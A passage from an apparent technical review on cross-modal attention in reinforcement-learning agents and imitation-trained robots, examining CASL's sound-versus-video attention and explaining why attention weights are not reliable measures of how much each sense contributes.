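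Some sound may have entered the agent's memory before t = 6, even though Omidshafiei and colleagues found that sound did not yet affect how much the LSTM kept or wrote. The input gate was lower then than at the signal, which limits how much background sound could have got in, but a low gate still lets some content through.

The same gap affects the result at t = 6. The gates might respond the same way to gold and iron, in which case only the content would differ between the two ores. A large share for sound shows that the sound triggered the overwriting, but not that the memory then held the type of ore. The agent's choice of tool is better evidence for that.

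The agent may have remembered the ore without relying on the cell state, because the option, or sub-policy, that CASL is following can also serve as a memory. In a puzzle about keys and doors, Omidshafiei and colleagues found that networks with options but no LSTM used the current option to remember the colour of a key. A mining agent could similarly switch to an option for fetching the shovel when it heard iron and keep following it, and the gate measure would not detect this form of memory.

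The measure treats the previous hidden state, h, as a separate input, so it also attributes the effect of remembered sound to memory. At t = 7, any information the agent retains about the ore's sound reaches the gates through h. Sound can therefore have a share of zero at the step when the agent picks up the shovel because it heard iron. The measure tracks only the current sound's effect on the gates, not the agent's overall reliance on what it has heard.

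Another limit is that the calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so when it removes the sound term, video keeps the weight it had while the sound was playing. If someone silenced the microphone, the attention layer would compute new weights, which would change the video term as well. In the invented example, if silence before the signal lowered the weight on sound from 0.4 to 0.2, the video term would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the gate from 0.883 to 0.900. This change of 0.017 is about eight times the 0.002 that the measure attributes to sound.

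In the mining agent, this indirect effect could matter most before t = 6, when the direct effect was close to zero. Part of the shift in weight from video to sound might have changed the memory simply by making the video features smaller. The published shares don't show whether this happened, because their calculation leaves out the attention layer.

Averaging over the cell state may also hide a large share for sound in a few entries. If an LSTM had 200 entries and sound had a share of 40% in the gates of just two of them, and none in the others, the average share would be 0.4%. That would look like zero on a plot, even though two entries are more than enough to store whether the ore is gold or iron.

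The gate results in Omidshafiei and colleagues' 2018 paper come from a single episode, so we don't know how regularly the attention rises before the signal, or whether the gates react to gold and iron in the same way. Running the same analysis on hundreds of episodes would have been easy with a task this small, and not doing so is a bigger weakness than the approximations in the measure.

### Why attention might rise early

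CASL's attention layer computes the weights for each step using the sound from that same step, so it does not need to anticipate a sound. The weight on sound could stay near zero until the ore's sound arrived and then jump. In the previous section's invented agent, a louder sound alone raised the weight on sound from 0.12 to 0.46 within one step.

The layer also does not take its own earlier weights as an input, so a high weight at t = 5 can prepare the layer for t = 6 only by changing the LSTM's memory. An agent that computed the weights from memory alone, before the new sound came in, would have to raise its attention in advance or miss the signal. CASL does not have to do this, so the early rise in attention needs some other explanation.

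The simplest explanation may be that the agent's view just before it reaches the ore resembles its view on arrival. Training rewards a high weight on sound at the ore, and the agent can produce one by raising the score for sound when it sees ore nearby. This also raises the weight a few steps earlier, when the ore is already fairly close. Suppose a video feature measures closeness to the ore and takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 as the agent approaches. If the score for sound minus the score for video is 4 times this feature minus 3, the weight on sound will be 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and then 0.73. Only the last weight is useful to the agent, and the earlier ones are side effects of the weight changing smoothly with closeness.

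The entropy bonus could also explain the increase, though not by itself. It competes with the agent's need for video, which may change along the way. In the previous section's example, moving all the weight from sound to video gained the agent 0.1, and a bonus of strength 0.05 kept the weight on sound at 0.12. If the gain from video fell to 0.02 as the agent got close to the ore, the best weight on sound would rise to 0.40, even though the sound was still useless.

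This second mechanism can raise the weight on sound to one half at most. A higher weight would mean that something in the task or the network favoured sound over video. Retraining the agent without the bonus would be a more direct test. If the weight on sound still rose on the way to the ore, the bonus could not be the main cause.

Omidshafiei and colleagues partly based their design on research into animal learning, including theories in which attention goes to whatever predicts high reward or whatever is most uncertain. The mining episode fits the second idea quite well. Until t = 6, the agent cannot know which ore it is approaching, and after that it no longer needs sound. But CASL has no term that measures uncertainty. If the agent's attention follows uncertainty, it must have learned this because it led to more reward, or because uncertainty happened to coincide with being near the ore.

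Testing the agent with a silent ore would help separate some of these possibilities. If attention to sound still rose as usual when the agent approached, the rise could not be a response to the ore's sound. Researchers could then change the image the agent sees while leaving its memory alone, or the reverse, to see which caused the rise. If the weight on sound stayed high after the agent had passed the silent ore, that would suggest the weight stays high until a sound arrives.

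### Does the agent choose when to store the sound?

Omidshafiei and colleagues interpret the gate results as showing that the agent attends to sound in anticipation, but "chooses not to embed it into memory until the appropriate moment". This goes further than their evidence. Before t = 6 there was no useful sound to store, so the agent had nothing useful to hold back. Its gates responded weakly to sounds that carried no information and strongly to one that did, which doesn't require the agent to choose when to store a sound.

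A weaker version of the claim could be true. The gates depend on the picture and on memory as well as on sound, so the agent might have learned to store the ore's sound only in the right circumstances. The large share for sound at t = 6 doesn't rule this out, because the sound might have its effect only when the picture is right.

Playing the ore's sound while the agent is still far away would test whether the agent's situation affects when it stores the sound. If the agent overwrote its memory at once, the timing would depend on the sound alone. If it did so only near the ore, there would be some basis for saying that the agent controls when it stores a sound. Even then, "chooses" would loosely describe a learned function that gives different outputs for different inputs.

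On their laboratory's website, Omidshafiei and colleagues say that filtering out irrelevant senses lets an agent use its limited resources, such as memory, more efficiently. In the mining episode, however, the attention layer let through more and more of the useless sound before t = 6 instead of filtering it out, and the gates kept that sound from triggering an overwrite.

After t = 6 the attention layer did the filtering, which may have protected the agent's memory. The agent had just stored the one fact it needed, and hearing the same sound again might have made it overwrite its memory again. In the invented example, the ore's sound with a weight of 0.6 pushes the forget gate down to 0.142. With no weight on sound and all of it on video, the gate would stay at 0.917, so the LSTM would keep most of what it had stored. To check whether the real agent has this protection, researchers could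 play it the sound of the other ore just after t = 6 and see which tool it picks.

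## Attention that moves between senses in later agents and robots

The evidence that CASL's attention to sound rises and falls comes from a handful of plots of one agent. Later agents and robots show similar shifts between senses, but most of them learned by imitation rather than from reward, and in some the designers built in the shift. Few of the researchers tested the attention weights directly.

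### A fixed rule in place of learned attention

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Modality Alignment and Importance Enhancement*, returned to the mining game with an agent trained by reward. They replaced CASL's learned attention with a fixed rule that gives more weight to whichever modality looks unusual. The network keeps a running mean, μ, and variance, v, for every feature. At each step it works out how far a feature f of modality m lies from its mean:

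d_m = (f_m − μ_m) / √(v_m + ε)

Softmax then turns the sizes of these deviations into weights:

λ_m = e^|d_m| / Σ e^|d_k|

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the sum runs over the modalities. Ma and colleagues reason that rare observations often carry more information.

For example, suppose a sound feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a video feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If background noise puts the sound feature at 0.25 and the picture puts the video feature at 0.6, both are half a standard deviation from their means, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If a new sound pushes the sound feature to 0.5, three standard deviations from its mean, its weight rises to 0.92. An irrelevant bang that moved the feature equally far would get the same weight, because the rule does not measure usefulness. Reward influences the weights only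 indirectly, by training the layers that compute the features, which can make the features respond more to ore than to bangs.

To show why the weights should change over time, Ma and colleagues built a grid world with two possible targets. The picture shows where both targets are but not which one is correct. A sound identifies the correct one, but only while the agent stands on a marked line. Elsewhere it hears noise. Agents with fixed weights failed to learn a good policy, whether video and sound were weighted 0.9 and 0.1, equally, or 0.1 and 0.9. The agent with changing weights did much better. As with CASL's attention layer, the changing weights probably just made a solution easier to find, because the network's next layer can undo any fixed weight.

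In the mining game, the weight on sound rose when the agent was near the ore and fell afterwards, when the agent needed vision to navigate. This resembles CASL's behaviour, but here the rule makes the pattern almost inevitable. The ore's sound is rare, so the sound features probably move far from their means when it plays and move back once it stops.

CASL's attention layer comes before its memory, whereas Ma and colleagues give each modality its own LSTM and apply the weights to the LSTMs' outputs. In their agent, a lower weight on sound therefore also reduces the influence of remembered sounds. Yet the agent still has to fetch the right tool after the weight falls, and the picture doesn't show which ore it found. Unless the agent's own movements recorded the type of ore, the remembered sound must have kept influencing its choice.

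Ma and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which score each part of an input by how strongly it affects the network's output. They made small changes to the picture and recorded how the policy responded. Just after the weight on sound rose, the policy became sensitive to the part of the picture that contained the matching tool. This is better evidence of the sound's effect on the agent's behaviour than the weights are, but it is still indirect, because the researchers changed the picture and not the sound. Playing the other ore's sound over the same pictures would show whether the sensitive area moves to the other tool.

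CASL was one of the baselines. In the mining game it was competitive but learned much more slowly than the new agent, which Ma and colleagues attribute to CASL's extra trainable parameters. Early in training its attention weights are partly random, so the agent gathers unreliable experience and then fits its attention to that experience. CASL did poorly in a navigation task where the picture or the sound alone was enough to find the goal.

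In a highway simulator with a camera and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), CASL averaged 2,145 points. Using lidar alone gave 2,153, joining the two inputs gave 2,457, and the new agent scored 2,611. These averages come from three training runs with standard deviations of more than 550 points, so the ranking is tentative, but there is no sign that CASL's attention helped. The new agent's lead can't be attributed entirely to the deviation rule, because it also has a component that trains the features of different senses to match one another.

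### Reward-trained grasping

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Grasping Deformable Objects via Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Modal Attention to Visuo-Tactile Inputs*, used reward to train a simulated gripper to lift soft objects without dropping or crushing them. The agent controls only how the two jaws open and close, not the arm's path. Its network matches queries from the camera image against the touch image, and vice versa. A softmax then produces two maps of weights that set how much of each image's features to keep.

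The researchers ran 20 test lifts per condition. The agent with cross-modal attention succeeded more often than agents that simply joined sight and touch at an early or late stage. An agent with vision alone succeeded in only 5% of lifts, even under the training conditions.

Touch clearly matters for this task, although the reward design may exaggerate the gap. At every step the agent receives a small reward for the share of its touch sensor under firm pressure, and an agent without touch cannot sense that pressure directly.

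Lee and colleagues compared success rates but did not plot the attention weights over time, so we don't know when the agent relied on touch, or whether its attention moved towards touch as the jaws closed. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), the weight on a listening agent grows as a reward-trained team approaches its goal, which is a closer parallel to CASL's early rise.

### From sight to touch in robots that imitate

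Touch is informative only during contact, and a robot that explores freely can press too hard and damage itself. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (Nazari, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a distinctive difficulty for reinforcement learning with touch. Learning from demonstrations avoids much of this difficulty, which may be why the clearest plots of attention shifting from vision to touch come from robots trained by imitation.

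Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, used 20 human demonstrations to teach a robot arm to strike matches. The robot's transformer receives one token each for the wrist camera, the touch sensor and the hand's velocity, so no sense has an advantage from having more tokens. In the run they plot, vision has the highest attention weight while the match approaches the striking surface. Touch has the highest weight from contact until the match lights, and then vision does again.

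Funk and colleagues plot the attention weights for the fifth of the 16 movements that the policy plans at a time. The robot makes only the first before the policy updates the plan, so this plot shows weights for a movement that the robot does not carry out. The weights for the first movement may well look similar, but the plot does not include them.

As a separate check, the researchers trained policies with only one of the two senses. In 30 attempts each, the policy with both senses succeeded 80% of the time, the touch-only policy about 30% and the vision-only policy 20%. The failures fit the attention plot, since without vision the robot mostly made contact in the wrong place, and without touch it mostly missed the surface or pressed with the wrong force.

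This is good evidence that the task calls for vision first and touch later, but weaker evidence about the policy in the plot, because the comparison policies had learned to manage without the missing sense. Performance without a sense also depends on how the policy was trained. When Funk and colleagues hid touch at random half the time during training, the policy lit 40% of matches using vision alone, twice as many as one trained entirely without touch.

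In *Play to the Score*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the senses moment by moment. They trained a robot by imitation to pour a set weight of steel beads from one cylinder into another. Attention was mostly on vision while the robot lined up the cylinders, then moved towards sound and touch as the beads flowed. In a policy with a different attention design, they masked one sense at a time and recorded the policy's confidence in its next action. Confidence dropped markedly when they masked vision while the robot lined up the cylinders, or sound during steady pouring.

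Vision and sound matter at the same stages in both policies, which suggests that the order in which they matter comes from the task. Feng and colleagues did not report the same masking test on the policy whose attention they plotted, but they did train versions of it that each lacked one sense. With 90 grams of beads at the start, the average error was 1.6 grams with all the senses, 10.6 without sound and 8.3 without touch.

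### Eggs and furniture

*Realtime Motion Generation with Active Perception Using Attention Mechanism for Cooking Robot* (Saito, Hiramoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a humanoid robot that learned to stir scrambled eggs from 32 demonstrations. Like CASL's, its attention mechanism combines the current input with a recurrent network's memory. It weights 68 separate numbers, 50 from images and 18 from touch, joint torque and joint angles. Attention changed abruptly when the robot's arm hid the pot from the camera. Torque gained weight in the second half of cooking, as the egg hardened, and the image of the whole scene lost weight near the end.

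These shifts may be much smaller than they look. The published formula passes the output of softmax through the function σ, which turns values between 0 and 1 into values between 0.5 and 0.73. The range is even narrower in practice, because tanh keeps the scores between −1 and 1 and softmax divides a total of 1 among 68 inputs. The weights can therefore range only from about 0.50 to 0.525, so the strongest possible weight is less than 5% above the weakest. Saito and colleagues rescaled the values in their plots, so a large change in colour could represent a tiny change in what gets through.

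Saito and colleagues tested the mechanism only by running the network without it. At the higher heat setting, the robot cooked plain egg successfully in all five trials with attention and in none of the five without it. In four of the failures it pushed too hard against the pot and stopped, and in the other it stirred only the side it could see. They conclude that without attention the robot relies too much on vision and cannot focus on touch and torque. But if the weights vary by less than 5%, it is hard to see how shifts between senses could make such a large difference. The attention step also scales every input to roughly half its size, which may have affected how well the network learned.

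Jiang and colleagues looked for shifts in attention over a longer task, in which their imitation-trained policy attaches a leg to a table in simulation. They divided the demonstrations by hand into six sub-tasks, from reaching for the table's base to screwing in the leg, and found clear differences in attention between them. They computed the attention weights by running the trained network over a recorded demonstration, not while the policy was controlling the robot. The sub-tasks also differ in their typical images and touch readings, and almost any attention layer would respond to those differences.

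The researchers did not remove any senses to see which ones the policy needed. They plan to train a policy for each sub-task using only the modalities with high attention weights. If those policies worked as well as ones trained with every sense, that would at least show that a policy can learn to do without the low-weight ones.

### Before the signal or after it

A plot can show whether an agent's attention rises before the useful signal, as CASL's did, only if that signal has a clear starting time.

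Match lighting meets this condition. The touch sensor responds only to changes in contact, so it provides no information until the match meets the surface. An earlier rise in the weight on touch would be recognizable as anticipation, but Funk and colleagues report that the weight rose once the match made contact, so attention followed the signal in that run. Blanking the touch sensor at contact would show whether the signal also caused the rise, just as silencing the ore would for CASL.

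Ma and colleagues' rule leaves little room for anticipation. The weight on sound can rise only if the sound features become more unusual or the video features become more ordinary. It might rise early if the view near the ore happened to be common, but this would not mean the agent expected a sound.

The egg and furniture studies cannot separate the two kinds of attention, because differences between whole sub-tasks don't show whether attention to touch rose before or after contact. In the egg-cooking network, each touch, torque or image input is 60% the network's own prediction from the previous step and 40% the new reading. Attention to torque could therefore rise because of a predicted force rather than a measured one.

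Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Visuo-Tactile Fusion with Predictive Force Attention for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested whether predicting future force improves attention over vision and touch. They trained a robot hand by imitation and used the force on its fingers to set the weights on the two senses. One version used only the current force, while another also used a prediction of future force. Both flipped a sponge in nine out of ten trials, but adding the prediction cut the average trial from 166 steps to 113. A failed trial counted as 300 steps, so the successful ones averaged about 151 steps without the prediction and 92 with it.

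Each version was tested in only ten trials, so this is modest evidence that looking ahead is useful. The weights moved from vision towards touch as the hand began to handle each object, though only slightly when it had to turn a cup to a set angle. Li and colleagues report the weights for only a few stages of each task, too few to show whether the weight on touch rose before contact.

*ReTac-ACT* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained by imitation to insert pegs into holes. Its gate between vision and touch depends only on the robot's joint positions, hand positions and gripper states. The gate shifts towards touch around the time of contact, but it cannot be responding to the touch readings, because it never receives them. It might shift just as far if the hand reached the same position with no hole there.

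Holding this gate constant reduced success from 90% to 35% over 20 trials, so its changes seem to matter. But the gate does not measure how much touch information reaches the policy, because touch features still get through, mixed with visual ones, even when the gate is fully set to vision.

In some other recent robots, the designers imposed the shift towards touch, so it is not evidence of what training discovered. *CAAT* (2026) uses a contact detector to switch the attention weights, and *Dream-Tac* (2026) boosts attention to touch according to how much the touch image has just changed. In both, attention follows the signal. *FeelWorld* (2026) uses predicted contact as the switch, so attention to touch could increase before contact. *VT-WAM* (2026) lets training set the weights, but adds a penalty whenever touch gets less attention than vision during contact.

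### The checks compared

The studies that tried to learn or compute useful shifts of attention usually checked their results by training another network without one of the senses or without the attention mechanism. None reports removing a whole sense from the same policy whose attention weights it plots.

| Study | Task | Training | Shift in attention | Before or after the signal | Independent check |
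|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | mining game | reward | to sound near the ore, then back to video | probably with the signal | saliency maps of the picture |
| Lee and colleagues | grasping soft objects | reward | not plotted | unknown | agents trained without touch or without attention |
| Funk and colleagues | match lighting | imitation | vision, then touch, then vision | after | policies trained with one sense |
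| Feng and colleagues | pouring beads | imitation | vision, then sound and touch | unclear | masking in a different policy; versions trained without a sense |
| Saito and colleagues | scrambled eggs | imitation | changes when the arm hides the pot; more torque later | unclear | network without attention |
| Jiang and colleagues | furniture assembly | imitation | differs between six sub-tasks | unclear | none |
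| Li and colleagues | handling objects with a robot hand | imitation | vision, then more touch | could come before; timing not shown | versions without attention or without predicted force |
| Ruan and colleagues | inserting pegs | imitation | towards touch around contact | could come before; gate receives no touch | gate held constant |

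## Why an attention weight is not a contribution

A sense's contribution is how much an output changes when that sense is missing. The sense with the highest attention weight may not contribute the most, although people usually read a plot of attention weights as a ranking of how much the agent depends on each sense. Weight and contribution can differ for at least five reasons, four of which arise even in an agent small enough to work through by hand.

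Suppose an agent has one sound feature, x_s, one video feature, x_v, and one output, y, which is its preference for turning left rather than right. If the attention layer concatenates the weighted features, then

y = w_s α_s x_s + w_v α_v x_v + m

Here α_s and α_v are the attention weights, m is whatever memory adds, and the downstream weights, w_s and w_v, are the learned numbers that the next layer applies to each sense. An attention plot shows only α_s and α_v.

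### Scale and sign

Suppose both features equal 1, and the attention weights are 0.1 on sound and 0.9 on video. If the downstream weights are 10 for sound and 1 for video, sound adds 1.0 to the output and video adds 0.9. Sound contributes slightly more than video with a ninth of the attention weight. Sound would also add 1.0 with an attention weight of 0.5 and a downstream weight of 2, so very different attention weights can produce the same contribution. The problem remains when the features are summed and both senses share the same downstream weights, because the earlier layers can produce larger features for sound.

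Attention weights are less reliable for comparing senses with each other than for comparing one sense over time. Once training ends, the downstream weights stay fixed, so if the sound feature also stays the same, doubling the attention weight on sound doubles what sound adds. A rise in that attention weight is therefore somewhat better evidence of sound's contribution than a high value is, but it is not proof, because whatever changes the attention weight often changes the features too.

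A modality with a large attention weight can also push against the action the agent takes. Suppose sound has an attention weight of 0.8 and a downstream weight of −2, while video has an attention weight of 0.2 and a downstream weight of 10. Sound then adds −1.6 to the score for turning left and video adds 2.0, so the agent turns left by a margin of 0.4. Someone reading a plot of the attention weights would think the agent turned left because of the sound, even though the sound pushed against that turn.

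In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for inputs that had a large attention weight but counted against the model's answer. They tested models that classify text or answer questions about pictures. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as it should if that input supported the answer. In many cases it became more confident. Raw attention weights did worst of the explanation methods tested, as expected, because an attention weight is never negative and so can't show that an input counts against the answer.

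### Blocking

A sense can also get most of the attention and have no effect on the next layer. If sound has an attention weight of 0.9 but the next layer gives it a weight of 0, sound adds nothing. Training does little to correct this if the next layer's weight on video is large enough to make up for video's small share of the attention.

Because the weights must sum to one, the layer must assign weight somewhere even when no sense is useful. Transformer researchers call a token that persistently collects weight this way an *attention sink*. Lin, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DyCo-RL* that the total attention on a modality does not distinguish this persistent pattern from a real shift of focus.

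Blocking can also vary from moment to moment. An LSTM's gates pass their input through the function σ, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. If sound adds 0.5 to an input of 0, the gate moves from 0.50 to 0.62, but if it adds 0.5 to an input of 6, the gate moves by only 0.001. The same attention weight on the same sound can thus have over a hundred times more effect on the gate at one moment than at another. Omidshafiei and colleagues measured a gap between weight and effect in the mining agent, whose weight on sound rose before the signal while sound had almost no direct effect on the gates.

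### Leakage

In CASL, the attention layer needs the sound as input to compute a weight for it. Sound can therefore affect the agent through this computation, even if the rest of the network uses no sound features.

Suppose the downstream weight is 0 for sound and 3 for video, the video feature is 1, and the agent turns left whenever y is above 2. During silence the layer splits its attention evenly, so y is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the agent goes straight. A beep lowers the attention weight on sound to 0.05 and raises the one on video to 0.95, so y rises to 2.85 and the agent turns left. The beep caused the turn, but the plot shows 95% of the attention on video at that moment.

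The measure that Omidshafiei and colleagues used on the gates holds the attention weights fixed, so it would miss this effect completely. The design of CASL does not rule out the effect, but it is unclear how much trained agents rely on it.

### Memory

In an agent with memory, the attention weight on a sense at one step does not measure what that sense contributed earlier. In the plain corridor, for example, one entry of the robot's memory might become 1 after a high tone and −1 after a low one. With a forget gate of 0.95, the entry shrinks to about 0.6 or −0.6 over the ten steps to the fork. If the downstream weight on that entry is 4, the entry adds 2.4 or −2.4 to the preference for turning left. Applying σ to that preference gives a probability of turning left of 0.92 after a high tone and 0.08 after a low one.

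The weight on sound at the fork can be zero in both cases. In the formula for y, the whole effect of the tone is in m. Plotting the weights for the full episode helps only a little, because the plot shows when sound could have entered memory but not which sounds stayed there.

### Mixing

Transformers add another gap between attention weight and contribution, because their tokens become more mixed with every layer. Suppose that in each layer an image token keeps 80% of its content and gets the other 20% from the written instruction. After three layers, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its content comes from the image and 49% from the instruction. If the action token then puts all its attention on image tokens, a plot of its attention weights will show none on language, although nearly half of the content it receives came from language.

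*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two robot policies trained by imitation, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Both are vision-language-action policies, which build on a model already trained on pictures and text, and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper tests them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Three of its groups, Goal, Spatial and Object, contain fairly short tasks, while most tasks in another group, LIBERO-10, have two parts.

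Their method, attention knockout, blocks chosen connections between tokens. Before softmax, the researchers add a huge negative number to the score for each blocked connection, which makes its weight effectively zero. The robot then attempts the task with the rest of the network unchanged. They could block connections either while the policy combines the image and the instruction or afterwards, while it computes actions from the result. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, out of 200 for each group of tasks.

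| Policy | Attention blocked | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| π0.5 | from actions to text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | from actions to image | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | between image and text | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | between image and text, and from actions to text | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |
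| OpenVLA | none | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| OpenVLA | from actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | from actions to image | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 1.0 |

In the Goal tasks, π0.5 did just as well when its actions could not attend to the text, so they don't need to attend to it there. But π0.5 still uses the instruction, because blocking the earlier exchange between image and text instead reduced success to 11.5%. The ten Goal tasks share one scene and differ in what the robot should do, so a policy that picked one at random would be right about 10% of the time. The instruction therefore seems to reach the actions through the image tokens.

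Shi and colleagues interpret the dominance of the image-to-action route to mean that language has a limited role in π0.5. The Goal results, however, suggest that language is essential, at least on those tasks, but that the information the policy needs from it is no longer in the text tokens by the time the policy computes its actions.

OpenVLA showed nearly the opposite pattern. Blocking attention from actions to text reduced success to zero in all tasks, while blocking attention from actions to the image left 44% success in the Spatial tasks. This may be because OpenVLA reads the image before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Its text tokens can therefore contain information from the image, but its image tokens can't contain information from the instruction. The researchers did not run a matching test of the earlier exchange between image and text, because at that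 stage they removed OpenVLA's image altogether.

Knockout can break a network as well as remove information from it. On LIBERO-10, blocking only the exchange between image and text left π0.5 with no successes, but also hiding the text from the actions raised success to 71.5%. The text tokens, cut off from the image, probably took on values unlike any in training, so attending to them did more harm than having no text. In the Goal tasks the two conditions gave nearly the same result, so the Goal result is easier to trust.

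Even tokens that contain none of the instruction can matter. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 succeeded 86.0% of the time when the words of the instruction were hidden from its actions, but 57.5% of the time when only a start-of-text marker and a newline were hidden. These two tokens may have picked up content from the others, or they may be attention sinks that the later layers depend on.

Mixing does not always erase the difference between modalities. *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plots the tokens of a model that predicts future camera and touch images. Tokens from different senses overlap in the early layers but separate again in the deeper ones. This is only weak evidence against mixing, because a token can remain recognisable as touch while carrying a good deal of visual information.

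### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers on language models have argued about whether attention explains a model's output since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these networks, a bidirectional LSTM produces a hidden state for each word, and an attention layer then weights these states.

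They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word, and how much the output changed when they removed the word. The agreement was weak. For film reviews, the correlation between the rankings by attention and by sensitivity was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the network's attention emphasised the word "waste", but they found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output for that review by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that it is misleading to present the attended words as the reason for a prediction if the network would have made the same prediction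 while attending to quite different words.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the network's decision changed. They compared this with removing a randomly chosen weight. They described the results for single weights as tentatively positive, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), Serrano and Smith concluded overall that attention is not a fail-safe indicator of importance.

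The best reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. Their replacements do not show that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Attention might also offer *an* explanation without being the only one, so the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

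To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible from the original network. They largely succeeded. On film reviews, one network's attention was at a distance of 0.615 from the original attention, out of a maximum of about 0.69, and the network classified the reviews just as well.

They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). The original weights had captured real information about which words matter that the alternative weights had lost. The alternative weights also did much worse than the original ones on two of the other three datasets, but just as well on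 the third, which concerned patients with anaemia.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the tasks needed attention. On one dataset of news articles, a network trained with equal attention weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned ones. They dropped that dataset from the rest of the study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

In their reply, they accepted part of the original case. They found the weak correlations convincing, and agreed that their own alternative networks should worry anyone who expects attention to give a single faithful explanation. So learned attention weights contain information about importance, but not enough to rely on without a further test.

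Little has changed since. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) called the matter an open discussion, and in 2025 Funk and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues were still plotting attention weights to show which senses a robot uses. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, treats the weights more cautiously, as a sign of where information can flow and not of whether the model uses it. When the model was strongly inclined to use the forbidden word, that word received 1.1% of the attention in cases where the model used it anyway and 1.2% in cases where the model avoided it. These figures are averages over many heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

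Lin and colleagues report a more favourable result for models that reason about pictures and were trained by reward. In 200 wrong answers, people marked which words described the image and which were reasoning from earlier text. Correct descriptions had more attention on the image than mistaken ones, and correct reasoning had more on the text. The researchers then increased attention to the appropriate modality at the mistaken words. For example, doubling the raw weights on an image that had 20% of the attention would give it 33% after rescaling. Moderate increases corrected some wrong answers, while large increases made results worse. So these weights affect the answer, at least in the last layer, where the researchers changed them, but this doesn't show that the size of a weight measures how much its modality contributed.

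### What carries over to one weight per sense

The argument from alternative weights is much weaker for an agent with two senses. The film reviews in these experiments averaged 179 words, so many different sets of weights could give the same prediction. This can happen with as few as three words. If giving all the weight to the first, second or third word would produce an output of 4, 2 or 0 respectively, then the output is 2 whether all the weight goes to the second word or is split evenly between the first and third. With two senses that would produce 4 and 0, only an even split gives 2.

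An exception occurs when both senses push the output to the same value, because every split of attention then gives the same result and the attention weights explain nothing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal attention weights is useful here, but a network trained that way from the start can learn different downstream weights. Its success therefore shows that the task doesn't require attention, though a particular trained agent may still use it.

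Mixing before the attention layer is less of a problem for CASL than for the language models, because CASL's layer weighs each sensor's features before they are mixed. A weight on sound therefore applies to sound. In the language models, Jain and Wallace suspected that their correlations were weak because each hidden state reflected the whole text rather than one word. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose from about 0.37 to 0.65. Tutek and Šnajder drew a similar conclusion and proposed training methods that keep each hidden state close to its own word. The problem also applies fully to the transformers in many robot policies.

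Leakage, by contrast, is probably worse with two senses. Removing a word that has 5% of the attention and rescaling the rest raises the other weights by about a twentieth, whereas removing sound when it has half of the attention doubles the weight on video. The problems of scale, sign and blocking carry over unchanged. The agent's memory adds another problem, which a network reading a single text doesn't have because all of that network's hidden states are still available when it makes its decision.

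### The best evidence from reinforcement learning

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest support for reading attention weights in a reward-trained agent. Its agent plays Atari games and attends to places in the picture, not to senses. A vision network turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 places. An LSTM produces four queries from its memory, and each query assigns weights to all 540 places. The LSTM receives only the four weighted sums, so the picture can affect the agent's play only through them.

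To test whether places with little weight mattered, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and rescaled the rest. The trained agent then played four games with the altered weights, 15 times each. They report that its performance did not get worse.

| Game | Score with small weights removed, as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
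| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

None of the four differences is statistically clear, but the uncertainties are large. The average across the games, weighted by precision, is about 93% ± 7%, so the test rules out a collapse but not a modest loss.

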